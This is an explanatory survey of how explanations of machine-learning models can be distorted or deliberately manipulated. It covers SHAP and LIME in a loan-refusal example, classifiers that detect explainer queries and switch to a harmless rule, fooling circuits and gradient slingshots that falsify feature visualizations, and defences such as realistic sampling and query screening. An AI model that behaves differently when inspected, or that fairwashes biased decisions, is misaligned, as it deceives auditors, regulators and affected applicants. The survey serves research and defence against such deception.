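# How explanations of AI models can be distorted or manipulated, from the model to the display

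## From a trained model to the explanation a user sees

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what models do. Many of the most accurate models, such as large neural networks and collections of hundreds of decision trees, have too many interacting parts for a person to follow. Developers therefore often train such a model first, then run a separate algorithm to produce a "post-hoc" explanation of its outputs. Pratama and Tseng (2026) write in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that this has become close to standard practice in credit risk.

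Because a separate algorithm produces the explanation, the explanation can be wrong about the model without any change in the model's decisions. Sometimes this happens by accident, and sometimes someone with something to hide causes it. The reader usually sees only a chart, a list of reasons or a letter, not the model or the algorithm. The explanation pipeline is the chain from the trained model through the explanation method to this display. At each of these three stages, people make choices that affect what the reader sees.

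### A refused loan

When a bank refuses a loan because of a model's prediction, the applicant may ask why. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, worked through such a case using a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 800 of the records to predict bad credit risk, leaving out sex, age and foreign-worker status. For one applicant, who wanted to repay over 48 months, the forest predicted a 70% probability of bad credit risk, which meant the loan was refused.

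By this point, somebody had already chosen which past loans to train on, which features to record, what type of model to use and where to set the cutoff between approval and refusal. The researchers set the cutoff at a 25% probability of bad risk to get enough refusals to study, and 134 of the 200 applicants in the test set were refused. A real bank would consider losses when setting the cutoff.

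The researchers then ran SHAP, the most widely used explanation method for tabular data. It returned a number for each of the forest's 17 input features, and they kept the three with the largest absolute values. SHAP's numbers account for the 70% score but not for the cutoff, which is not a feature of the applicant, although the refusal depends on it just as much.

To produce a letter for the applicant, the researchers gave the three numbers to a language model, along with the applicant's record, averages for accepted applicants, and instructions on content and style. The letter listed the length of the loan first (48 months, against an average of around 18 among approved applicants), then the checking account, with a balance between 0 and 200 marks, and then a credit history that had counted in the applicant's favour. The comparison with 18 months comes from the averages in the prompt, not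 from SHAP, but the applicant cannot tell where each part of the letter came from.

Different people may make these choices. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) distinguish the explanation provider, who produces the explanation, from the explanation recipient, who requests it, and they point out that the provider does not have to own the model. A lender might buy its scores from one firm and its explanation software from another, and have its own staff write the template for the letter.

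### What the methods compute

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the applicant's record, and $f(x)$ is the predicted probability that the applicant is a bad credit risk. A local explanation accounts for one output $f(x)$, while a global explanation describes the whole model. Some explanation methods only require running the model on chosen inputs, but others need access to its internal parameters.

An attribution is a number given to each input feature for its share in one prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who introduced SHAP, took their attributions from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it jointly. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output given only the applicant's values for the features in $S$. Feature $i$ then receives

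$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in expected output from adding feature $i$ to those in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a model uses only loan length and account balance, and its average output over all applicants is 0.30. The output rises to 0.50 given this applicant's loan length alone, to 0.40 given the balance alone, and to 0.70 given both. Loan length adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so it is credited with the average, 0.25. The balance adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so it is credited with 0.15. The two credits add up to 0.40, the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output.

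Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP values are the only additive attribution that satisfies three conditions: the numbers must sum to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature whose contribution grows must not get a smaller number. But the proof takes $v$ as given, and much of the freedom in SHAP is in choosing $v$. Most models cannot run with blanks in the record, so implementations fill the blanks with values from other people's records, usually as if the features were independent of one another. This can produce unrealistic records, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. Someone also has to choose which records to draw the values from. Pratama and Tseng used a sample of 200.

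LIME works by local imitation. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the algorithm makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, weights the copies by their closeness to the original, and fits a simple model to the results:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

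Here $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ its simplified form, for instance a list of which words of a text remain. $G$ is the family of simple models, typically linear ones, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features. The weights of the selected model $g$ are the attributions. The user of LIME has to set the width $\sigma$, which determines how far the neighbourhood of the applicant extends. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that where a model is highly non-linear even close to $x$, no faithful linear explanation may exist, though the fit on the altered copies gives some indication of this.

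Gradient methods use the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$, which measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for image classifiers, took the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the results as a heatmap whose brightest pixels affect the class score most. This takes a single backward pass through the network but requires access to the network's internals. It wouldn't help explain the loan applicant's result, because a forest's output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A bank could use this method only with a model whose output varies smoothly.

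A counterfactual explanation leaves shares aside and states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, they search for a record $x'$ close to $x$ whose output reaches a target $y'$:

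$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

In practice, the search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which measures how much the feature typically varies. This form of distance favours answers that change few features.

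The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of $d$. Wachter and her co-authors trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes that would raise the prediction to average for a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Plain squared distance gave a grade average of 5.3, which is outside the expected range, and hardly changed the exam score. The distance above gave an exam score of 33.5 and left the grade average the same. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white. Counterfactuals for white students did not change race, even though the same network scored everyone. A counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is therefore no evidence that the attribute had no effect on the prediction.

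A surrogate model is a simple, readable model, such as a short decision tree, trained to imitate the complex model and shown in its place. It learns to predict the complex model's outputs, not the loans' actual outcomes. LIME's linear fit is in effect a surrogate for one small neighbourhood, whereas a global surrogate imitates the forest across all applicants.

Language models can put another method's numbers into prose, as in the loan case, or explain their own answers, for instance in the chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before answering. Even rewording an explanation can change its meaning. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) contains several versions of the explanation for one credit applicant who had asked for 3,632. One presents that amount as raising the likelihood of a "bad" rating. Another presents it as the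 main reason for a "good" rating, on the ground that it "may signal confidence in repayment ability".

### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's output. If the forest refused the applicant mainly because of the length of the loan, an explanation must put length first to be faithful on that point. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. A letter that blames thin savings may be plausible because people expect banks to care about savings, even if the refusal was mainly due to the loan's length. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two apart and suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to assess a prediction of reoffending.

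Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness and much easier to measure. It is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it stands for, so a tree that agrees with the forest on 190 of 200 applicants has a fidelity of 95%. *How do I fool you?* (2019) uses the equivalent form $1-L(E,B)$, where $L$ is the disagreement between the explanation $E$ and the black box $B$. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on explanations, make explicit that the figure depends on the set of inputs $P$ over which somebody computes it:

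$$\mathrm{fid}_P(F,\tilde F)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\bigl[F(x)=\tilde F(x)\bigr]$$

Local fidelity is measured on inputs close to one applicant's, and global fidelity over all possible inputs. A surrogate can score well on one and badly on the other.

High fidelity does not establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that inferring faithfulness from fidelity assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption fails easily, for example where postcode closely tracks ethnicity. A tree that splits on postcode may then give nearly every applicant the same prediction as a model that uses ethnicity.

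People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning by judging whether it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Different tests make different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict faithfulness was unattainable because explanations simplify,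 and proposed measuring it by degrees.

### Accident and intent

A distortion is any departure of an explanation from the model's behaviour, and a manipulation is a deliberate distortion. Pratama and Tseng found an accidental distortion in a credit-risk system they had built in the way the literature recommends, passing only the top-ranked attributions to a small language model with strict instructions. In one case they audited, the text presented three of four factors as raising the applicant's risk when the attributions had scored them as lowering it. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a manipulation in which an attacker intercepts a financial assistant's explanation text on its way to the screen and rewrites it to win the user over, without changing the model's output.

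Some developers train models to produce explanations that experts approve of, such as heatmaps that stay on the object and off the background. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this closely resembles an attack, because the training may have taught the model to ignore the background or may only have forged the heatmap. The finished explanation does not always show which of these happened.

Explanations can be manipulated without saying anything false. Goethals and her co-authors imagine a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant either that belonging to the favoured group would have secured the loan or that doubling their income would have. By always giving the income explanation, the bank hides the discrimination. This is a case of fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

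### Who can alter what

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attackers by whether they can change the input, the model or the whole system. They treat tampering with the training data as an indirect way of changing the model.

| What changes | What the attacker needs | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Control of the record and, usually, knowledge of the model's parameters | Small edits to the application leave the refusal in place and alter the stated reasons |
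| Training data | A way to add or alter past records | Planted loan records yield a model with similar decisions and different attributions |
| Model | Access or authority to retrain or replace it | Developers swap in a model that decides alike and explains differently |
| Whole system | Control over the model, the explanation method and the links between them | The original model decides, and a harmless-looking second model supplies the reasons |

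*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes these attacks in terms of $g(f,x)$, the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$. An attack on the input replaces $x$ with a similar $x'$ for which $f(x)\approx f(x')$ but $g(f,x)\neq g(f,x')$. An attack on the model replaces $f$ with an $f'$ for which $f(x)\approx f'(x)$ but $g(f,x)\neq g(f',x)$. The attacker has to keep the outputs close because a drop in accuracy or a change in familiar decisions would reveal the tampering. Other attacks change the decision and preserve the old explanation to hide the change.

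Pachl, Langer and colleagues found in *A View on Vulnerabilites* that most published attacks assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, which makes developers and malicious insiders more likely attackers than ordinary users. The surveys differ on how relevant attacks through training data are. Noppel and Wressnegger consider this an open question, and they think the one technique they describe, surrounding a target record with planted ones, takes a lot of effort for the few explanations it alters. Baniecki and Biecek list data poisoning among the ten most common attacks, partly because they also count attacks that bias the sample from which the method computes its explanation, which require no retraining.

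An attacker who controls the whole system has a far easier task. They can keep the original model for every prediction but take the explanations from somewhere else, so checking the system's decisions against the model's would show perfect agreement. Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme does not cover how explanations are presented, so rewriting text on its way to the screen should be added to it as a further point of attack.

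For the bank, the explanation stage is the easiest to manipulate. Goethals and her co-authors concentrate on it because a provider may lack the authority to change the data or the model. They describe three strategies. The provider can switch to another explanation technique, since techniques often disagree about the same decision. It can keep the technique and change its settings or implementation, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood. It can also exploit chance, by rerunning a randomised method until a convenient explanation appears or by picking one of the several explanations that some methods return. None of this requires an attacker's usual skills, and every explanation sent out remains technically correct. A provider willing to go further could add irrelevant features to explanations or invent explanations entirely.

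### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Whether a provider would want to do any of this depends on its relation to the recipient. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a setting cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing from the explanation. Examples are engineers debugging their own model and a company developing a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. If two explanation methods disagree in such a setting, everyone has reason to investigate why. In an adversarial setting, the parties' interests conflict. The refused applicant may want grounds to contest the decision, and the bank, which usually built the system and supplies the explanation, would prefer to give none.

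Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations cannot serve their purpose in adversarial settings. An explanation can justify trust or support a challenge to a decision only if it is true. Trust between people grows over repeated exchanges in which a bad explanation has later consequences for the speaker, whereas a loan refusal is often a single exchange. They add that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision that anyone could compare with the provider's explanation. The provider can therefore choose whichever explanation suits it, and nobody can show that it lied.

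There is no single correct way to divide a score of 70% among 17 features, but anyone who can run the forest can check what it returns for the same applicant with a 24-month loan. The applicant cannot check this, because only the bank can run the forest. Goethals and her co-authors also observe that having many possible explanations can help applicants, even in a loan dispute, if the provider gives them several instead of one.

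A setting can change even if the pipeline doesn't. SHAP values that helped a bank's engineers find a bug may later go into a refusal letter. Bordt and colleagues call medical diagnosis cooperative only "to a degree". That qualification is warranted, because Goethals and her co-authors describe how a hospital or device manufacturer could choose an explanation that shifts the blame for a surgical mistake to someone or something else.

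## Models that behave differently when an explanation method queries them

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered records, many of which are off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model receives in use.

If software can recognise the artificial records that an explanation method uses to query a model, the model's owner can apply one rule to them and another to real people. The explanation then describes the rule for artificial records. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this to the diesel cars whose software cut emissions only when it detected a test.

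### A classifier with two rules

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, were the first to build such a model. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and has to let customers and regulators query it. The company controls the model but not the explanation method. Its classifier $e$ combines a biased rule $f$ with a harmless rule $\psi$:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ comes from the real data distribution}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

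The classifier needs a detector of synthetic inputs to decide which case applies. To build one, the researchers altered copies of real records in the same way as LIME, which adds random noise to each value, or SHAP. They labelled the originals "real" and the copies "synthetic", then trained a random forest of 100 trees to tell them apart. LIME's copies were easy to spot, because they lay well apart from the real records even in a plot that reduced all the features to two dimensions.

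The experiments used three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and their predicted risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities. German Credit contains 1,000 loan applications, including the refused loan in the opening example. The biased rule used a single feature in each dataset: race for COMPAS, the white share of the population for Communities and Crime, and gender for German Credit. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the harmless rule used one or two random features added to the data. For German Credit, it used an existing feature, the loan's instalments as a percentage of income.

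The biased rule used only the sensitive feature, so a faithful explanation would have ranked that feature first in every test case. The table gives the share of cases in which it still ranked first.

| Dataset | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 16% | 33% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| German Credit | at most 9% | 15% | not tested |

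Under LIME, the sensitive feature ranked second or third about as often as features that neither rule used, so a reader who saw the top three would have had no reason to suspect it. When there were two harmless features, they ranked first and second in nearly every LIME explanation. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's weight for race changed from −0.42 to 0.

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool because its values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP divides it among several features, including race. The paper's introduction says that neither method flagged the sensitive feature for any test case, which overstates how often SHAP was fooled.

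The classifiers built to deceive LIME matched the biased rule on every real test record, while those built to deceive SHAP matched it on 91% of records for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. The mismatches arise when the detector mistakes a real record for a synthetic one and the classifier applies the harmless rule, so a lender using it to discriminate would fail to do so in some cases.

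### How good the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and measured each by its F1 score, which combines the share of synthetic records a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. LIME kept ranking race first when the detector was weak, but failed abruptly once the score passed about 0.8. SHAP became less reliable from about 0.45, but the decline was gradual, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reran the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME*, mostly with the original code, and got nearly identical results.

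An attacker can easily reach the accuracy needed to fool LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) rebuilt the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, and the random forest separated LIME's records from real ones with 99% balanced accuracy on all three datasets. For SHAP's records, its balanced accuracy was between 71% and 85%.

The attacker does not need to know the exact settings of the explanation method. When Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood and the number of background records in SHAP, the deception worked as well as before. But an attack built for one method may not work on another. Classifiers built against LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built against SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

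### Gender in the loan case

Suppose the bank in the opening example uses a model that refuses women and approves men. A woman applies for a loan, the detector classifies her record as real, and the biased rule refuses her. When someone runs LIME on the decision, every altered copy of her record has noise in several fields, so the detector sends the copies to the harmless rule, which refuses anyone whose instalments would take too much of their income. LIME fits its linear model to those outputs and gives nearly all the weight to the instalments. A refusal letter based on these weights would give the instalments as the reason, although a man with the same instalments would have got the loan.

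The deception works less well for a woman whose instalments would be low. The bank has refused her, but the harmless rule would approve her, so LIME's linear model would predict approval. Slack and colleagues counted which features ranked highest but didn't check whether the explanation matched the decision, so their figures don't show how often this mismatch would happen. The bank could make it rarer by choosing a harmless rule that usually agrees with the biased one.

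The two-rule model is useful to a bank when somebody else runs the explanation method, such as a regulator allowed to query the model but not to inspect its code. A bank that writes its own letters does not need such a model, because it can pick a convenient explanation itself.

### Images synthesized to activate a neuron

The same weakness affects feature visualization, a method for finding what a single unit in an image-recognition network responds to. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. If the image fills with feathers, researchers infer that the unit detects feathers. The synthesized image differs from a photograph as much as LIME's noisy copies differ from real loan applications.

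Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this with what they called a fooling circuit, which they built into Inception-V1, a standard image classifier. They took one unit $F$ that responds to feathers and another, $D$, that responds to donuts. They then trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during visualization. The wiring of their new unit $A$ amounts to

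$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(F-k(1-E)\bigr)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and $k$ is a very large constant. For a photograph, $E=1$, the first term vanishes and $A$ equals $F$. During visualization, $E=0$, the second term vanishes and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

$E$ has the same role as the detector in the loan case, and it classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. The researchers repeated the circuit to shuffle the visualizations of the entire last layer, and they used a hand-coded filter to make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. Altering all the last layer's visualizations lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

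The researchers also manipulated feature visualizations without a classifier. Visualization drives units to much higher activations than photographs do, so they modified another network, ResNet-50, by adding units that activate only above a threshold no training photograph reaches. These units stay inactive in normal use and dominate during visualization. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

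An inspector who can read the network's architecture could find such additions. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that retrains the existing weights instead. Its example is a weapon detector that classifies assault rifles as harmless because someone flipped the labels in its training data. Before the manipulation, visualizing the network's rifle feature would have helped an auditor discover the flaw. Afterwards, the visualization resembled a penguin. The detector still classified every rifle as harmless, and its accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

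As a simple check, Bareeva and colleagues also proposed looking at the real photographs that activate the feature most. None of the top 100 for the manipulated rifle feature showed a penguin, so an auditor who compared them with the visualization would notice the mismatch. Geirhos and colleagues also advise combining visualizations with real images, but they warn that other researchers have manipulated which images rank highest.

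### When a visualization can be trusted

Most networks contain no fooling circuit, and Geirhos and colleagues thought such an attack might rarely be plausible. To test whether ordinary networks also process visualizations and photographs differently, they fed both through an unmodified Inception-V1 and compared the activations layer by layer. On their similarity scale, 1 is the level for photographs of the same class and 0 is the level for photographs of different classes.

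Through the first two thirds of the network, visualizations had similarity scores close to 0, meaning that a visualization for "cat" had about as little in common with cat photographs as photographs of airplanes did. Similarity rose only in the last third. A visualization can therefore activate the "cat" unit by a different route through the network than cat photographs do, even when no one has tampered with the network. The test covered last-layer units of one network and one visualization method, so the size of the gap may differ for other units, networks or methods.

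The researchers then proved a limit that applies even to perfect visualizations. The most that such a method can provide is the input that activates a unit most, the input that activates it least, and the two activation values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. They asked how well a person with this information could predict the unit's activation on a new image. Someone who always guesses the midpoint is never off by more than half the range:

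$$\left|f(x)-\frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2}\right|\le\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

For neural networks in general, no rule for predicting a unit's activation from its visualization can guarantee an error below half the range between the unit's minimum and maximum activation. For any such rule, there is a unit with the same visualization on which the rule is off by at least that much for some input. A further theorem shows that the visualization cannot guarantee even that a person will correctly predict whether the activation on a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

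Two units can have identical visualizations and still respond differently to the same image. Suppose an image has two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and one unit computes $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ while another computes $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are fully bright and their minimum of 0 when both are dark, so their visualizations are identical. If only the first pixel is bright, one unit outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1. Of the function types the researchers examined, only constants and straight-line functions of a single input allowed reliable predictions on all their criteria. If someone knows that a unit's activation changes slowly enough with its input, they can also reliably predict whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

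These worst-case results rule out any guarantee that visualizations are reliable when nothing else is known about the network, but they don't establish how often visualizations mislead in practice. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming those hypotheses. They consider it unreliable for an auditor who did not train the model.

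### Sampling realistic inputs

The obvious defence is to make the explanation method's queries look like real records. The detector would then mistake them for real records, and LIME or SHAP would receive the biased rule's outputs. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) replaced LIME's noise with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates records and another learns to tell them from real ones. They tested this version against the two-rule classifier, first with a detector trained on ordinary LIME records and then with one trained on the new generator's output. The table gives the share of explanations that ranked the sensitive feature first.

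| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | Realistic sampling, attacker unprepared | Realistic sampling, attacker has the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.7% | 82.7% |
| German Credit | 0% | 61.2% | 16.8% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

Discarding the least realistic records raised the last column to 84.3%, 28.8% and 6.2%. Full access to the generator is a strong assumption, but a bank could train a similar one on its own loan records. Even then, more than two thirds of the explanations on the German data would rank another feature above gender.

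Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three other generators and let the attacker use them too. The best, built from random forests, made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit but not on Communities and Crime. They suspect this is because many features in that dataset are shares of a whole, such as the percentages of different ethnic groups. These shares must add up to 100%, a constraint that a generator easily violates and a detector can learn. Another generator, probably badly tuned, made LIME less robust than before. The researchers also tested IME, an older and slower method that estimates Shapley values by pure sampling. It resisted the attack fairly well with its original sampling, and they suggest it for sensitive uses.

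How much protection is enough depends on how many explanations a person sees. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that a few explanations that reveal the bias would be enough to alert an inspector. An inspector who explains a hundred decisions could catch the German Credit model even if only 17% of the explanations revealed its bias, but a refused applicant, who gets one explanation, would probably miss it.

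Realistic sampling has drawbacks. The generator needs tuning and data like the model's training data, which is why Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to that data. Their generators also changed LIME's explanations considerably when there was no attack, although they barely changed SHAP's. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) reports that explanations of a feature's average effect were, on average, less stable under changes to the data when the sampling respected the relations between features.

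Unrealistic records are sometimes the only way to separate the effects of features that normally go together. If nearly all long loans in the bank's data are also large, a realistic sampler will produce few long, small loans, so LIME's samples will provide little evidence of whether the model uses length or amount.

Similar defences exist for SHAP. Baniecki and Biecek list one that draws replacement values from records close to the applicant's, and another that uses "knockoffs", artificial values that preserve the statistical relations between features. Carmichael and Scheirer note that it is unclear whether the first method keeps SHAP's mathematical properties. They also describe CLIME, a constrained form of LIME that blocks the attack but works only on discrete data and needs experts to write the constraints by hand.

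In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until the activations inside the network are distributed as they are for real photographs, instead of pushing one unit's activation as high as possible. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the resulting images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO, a leading earlier method. An image takes about 40 seconds to make, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO. Görgün and colleagues evaluated the method on ordinary networks, so its resistance to a fooling circuit is unknown. Avoiding extreme activations should help against the silent units. However, the images are not photorealistic, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge, so a classifier such as $E$ might still recognise them.

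### Combining explanations and screening queries

Chauhan and colleagues tried to counter the attack by combining LIME and SHAP, which have different weaknesses. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. On COMPAS, it identified race in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which its identification rate fell more gradually than LIME's.

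This is a modest gain. A random forest separates LIME's records from real ones almost perfectly, so an attacker has no reason to use the less accurate detectors against which SHLIME does best. Because SHLIME multiplies the LIME and SHAP values, an attack that pushes LIME's value for race to zero also makes the product zero, however large the SHAP value is. Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a detector designed for the combination would be a fairer test. They also did not measure how good SHLIME's explanations are without an attack.

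Carmichael and Scheirer left the explanation methods as they were and screened the queries. Their program finds the real records closest to each synthetic one and compares the model's outputs. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the typical distance to neighbours that received the same output as the synthetic record, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to those that received a different one. The score is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

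In the loan case, the harmless rule may approve a noisy copy of the woman's application even though the most similar real applications, mostly from women, were refused. The copy then gets a low score. If low scores are much more common among synthetic records than among real ones, the model is probably treating the two differently. The program can also discard the low-scoring records and draw new ones before LIME or SHAP computes the explanation. With this screening, race was again among the most important features in the COMPAS explanations.

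Some cutoffs caught every attack in the experiments without a false alarm. The range of such cutoffs was wider for SHAP, where models without the deception scored 0.00 or lower on the overall measure and manipulated ones scored at least 0.12. It was very narrow for LIME, where a COMPAS model without the deception scored 0.11 and a manipulated Communities and Crime model scored 0.12. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know where to put the cutoff. The auditor would also need a representative set of real records and permission to run the model many times, although a tenth of the COMPAS data worked almost as well as the full set.

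Not all newer explanation methods have adopted these defences. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still presents keeping queries close to real data as the remedy. *VARSHAP* (2025), an attribution method, adds independent noise to each feature and leaves protection against this attack to future work. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) shows further ways to manipulate a model so that LIME's explanations become uninformative or hide the features that determine the model's output.

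## Models whose gradients and counterfactuals change while their predictions stay the same

Gradient methods don't need synthetic records, so a classifier can't fool them by switching rules when it detects such records. But the slopes these methods measure describe changes to one feature while the others stay the same, and the data may contain no such cases. Training constrains a model's outputs on records like those in the training data, but not its slopes in directions where there are no records.

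### Two models that agree on every applicant

Suppose a bank records the length of each loan in months, $x_1$, and the number of monthly instalments, $x_2$. The two numbers are always equal, so all the data lie on the line $x_2=x_1$. Consider two models that compute a risk score:

$$f(x)=x_1,\qquad g(x)=x_1+10\,(x_2-x_1)$$

On the line, the bracket is zero. Both models return 48 for a 48-month loan, and they agree on every other loan the bank has made, so no test on real applicants can tell them apart. Their gradients have little in common:

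$$\nabla f=(1,\,0),\qquad \nabla g=(-9,\,10)$$

In the first gradient, only the length of the loan matters, while in the second, a longer loan sharply lowers the risk and more instalments raise it. Each gradient is correct for its own model, because the models give different results for a 48-month loan with only 24 instalments, where $f$ returns 48 and $g$ returns −192. The bank makes no such loans, so anyone who wants a different explanation can replace the 10 with another number without losing accuracy.

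The data do determine the slope along the line. Projecting each gradient onto the line isolates that slope by removing the part at right angles to the line. The projection turns any gradient $(a,b)$ into $\left(\frac{a+b}{2},\frac{a+b}{2}\right)$, so both models' gradients become $(0.5,\,0.5)$.

### How much of an explanation the data leave open

With two features, the data leave one direction open. An image has thousands of pixel values, but most combinations of them look like static, and researchers commonly assume that real images lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. They call this surface the data manifold. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved what follows if the assumption holds. Let the inputs have $D$ dimensions and the manifold $d$. For any classifier $g$ with bounded slopes and any target explanation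 $h^t$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that gives the same output as $g$ everywhere on the manifold and whose gradient explanation $h_{\tilde g}$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(h_{\tilde g}(x)_i-h^t(x)_i\bigr)^2\le\frac{d}{D}$$

The proof extends the reasoning about the line. Agreement on the manifold fixes the slopes in $d$ directions and leaves the other $D-d$ free, so the attacker sets those to match the target exactly. After a harmless rescaling, each of the $d$ fixed slopes can miss its target by at most 1, which gives the bound. For greyscale images with 784 pixels, the researchers used a 30-dimensional estimate of the manifold, which makes the bound about 0.04. They proved the same result for gradient times input and for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. LRP passes the output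 score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer.

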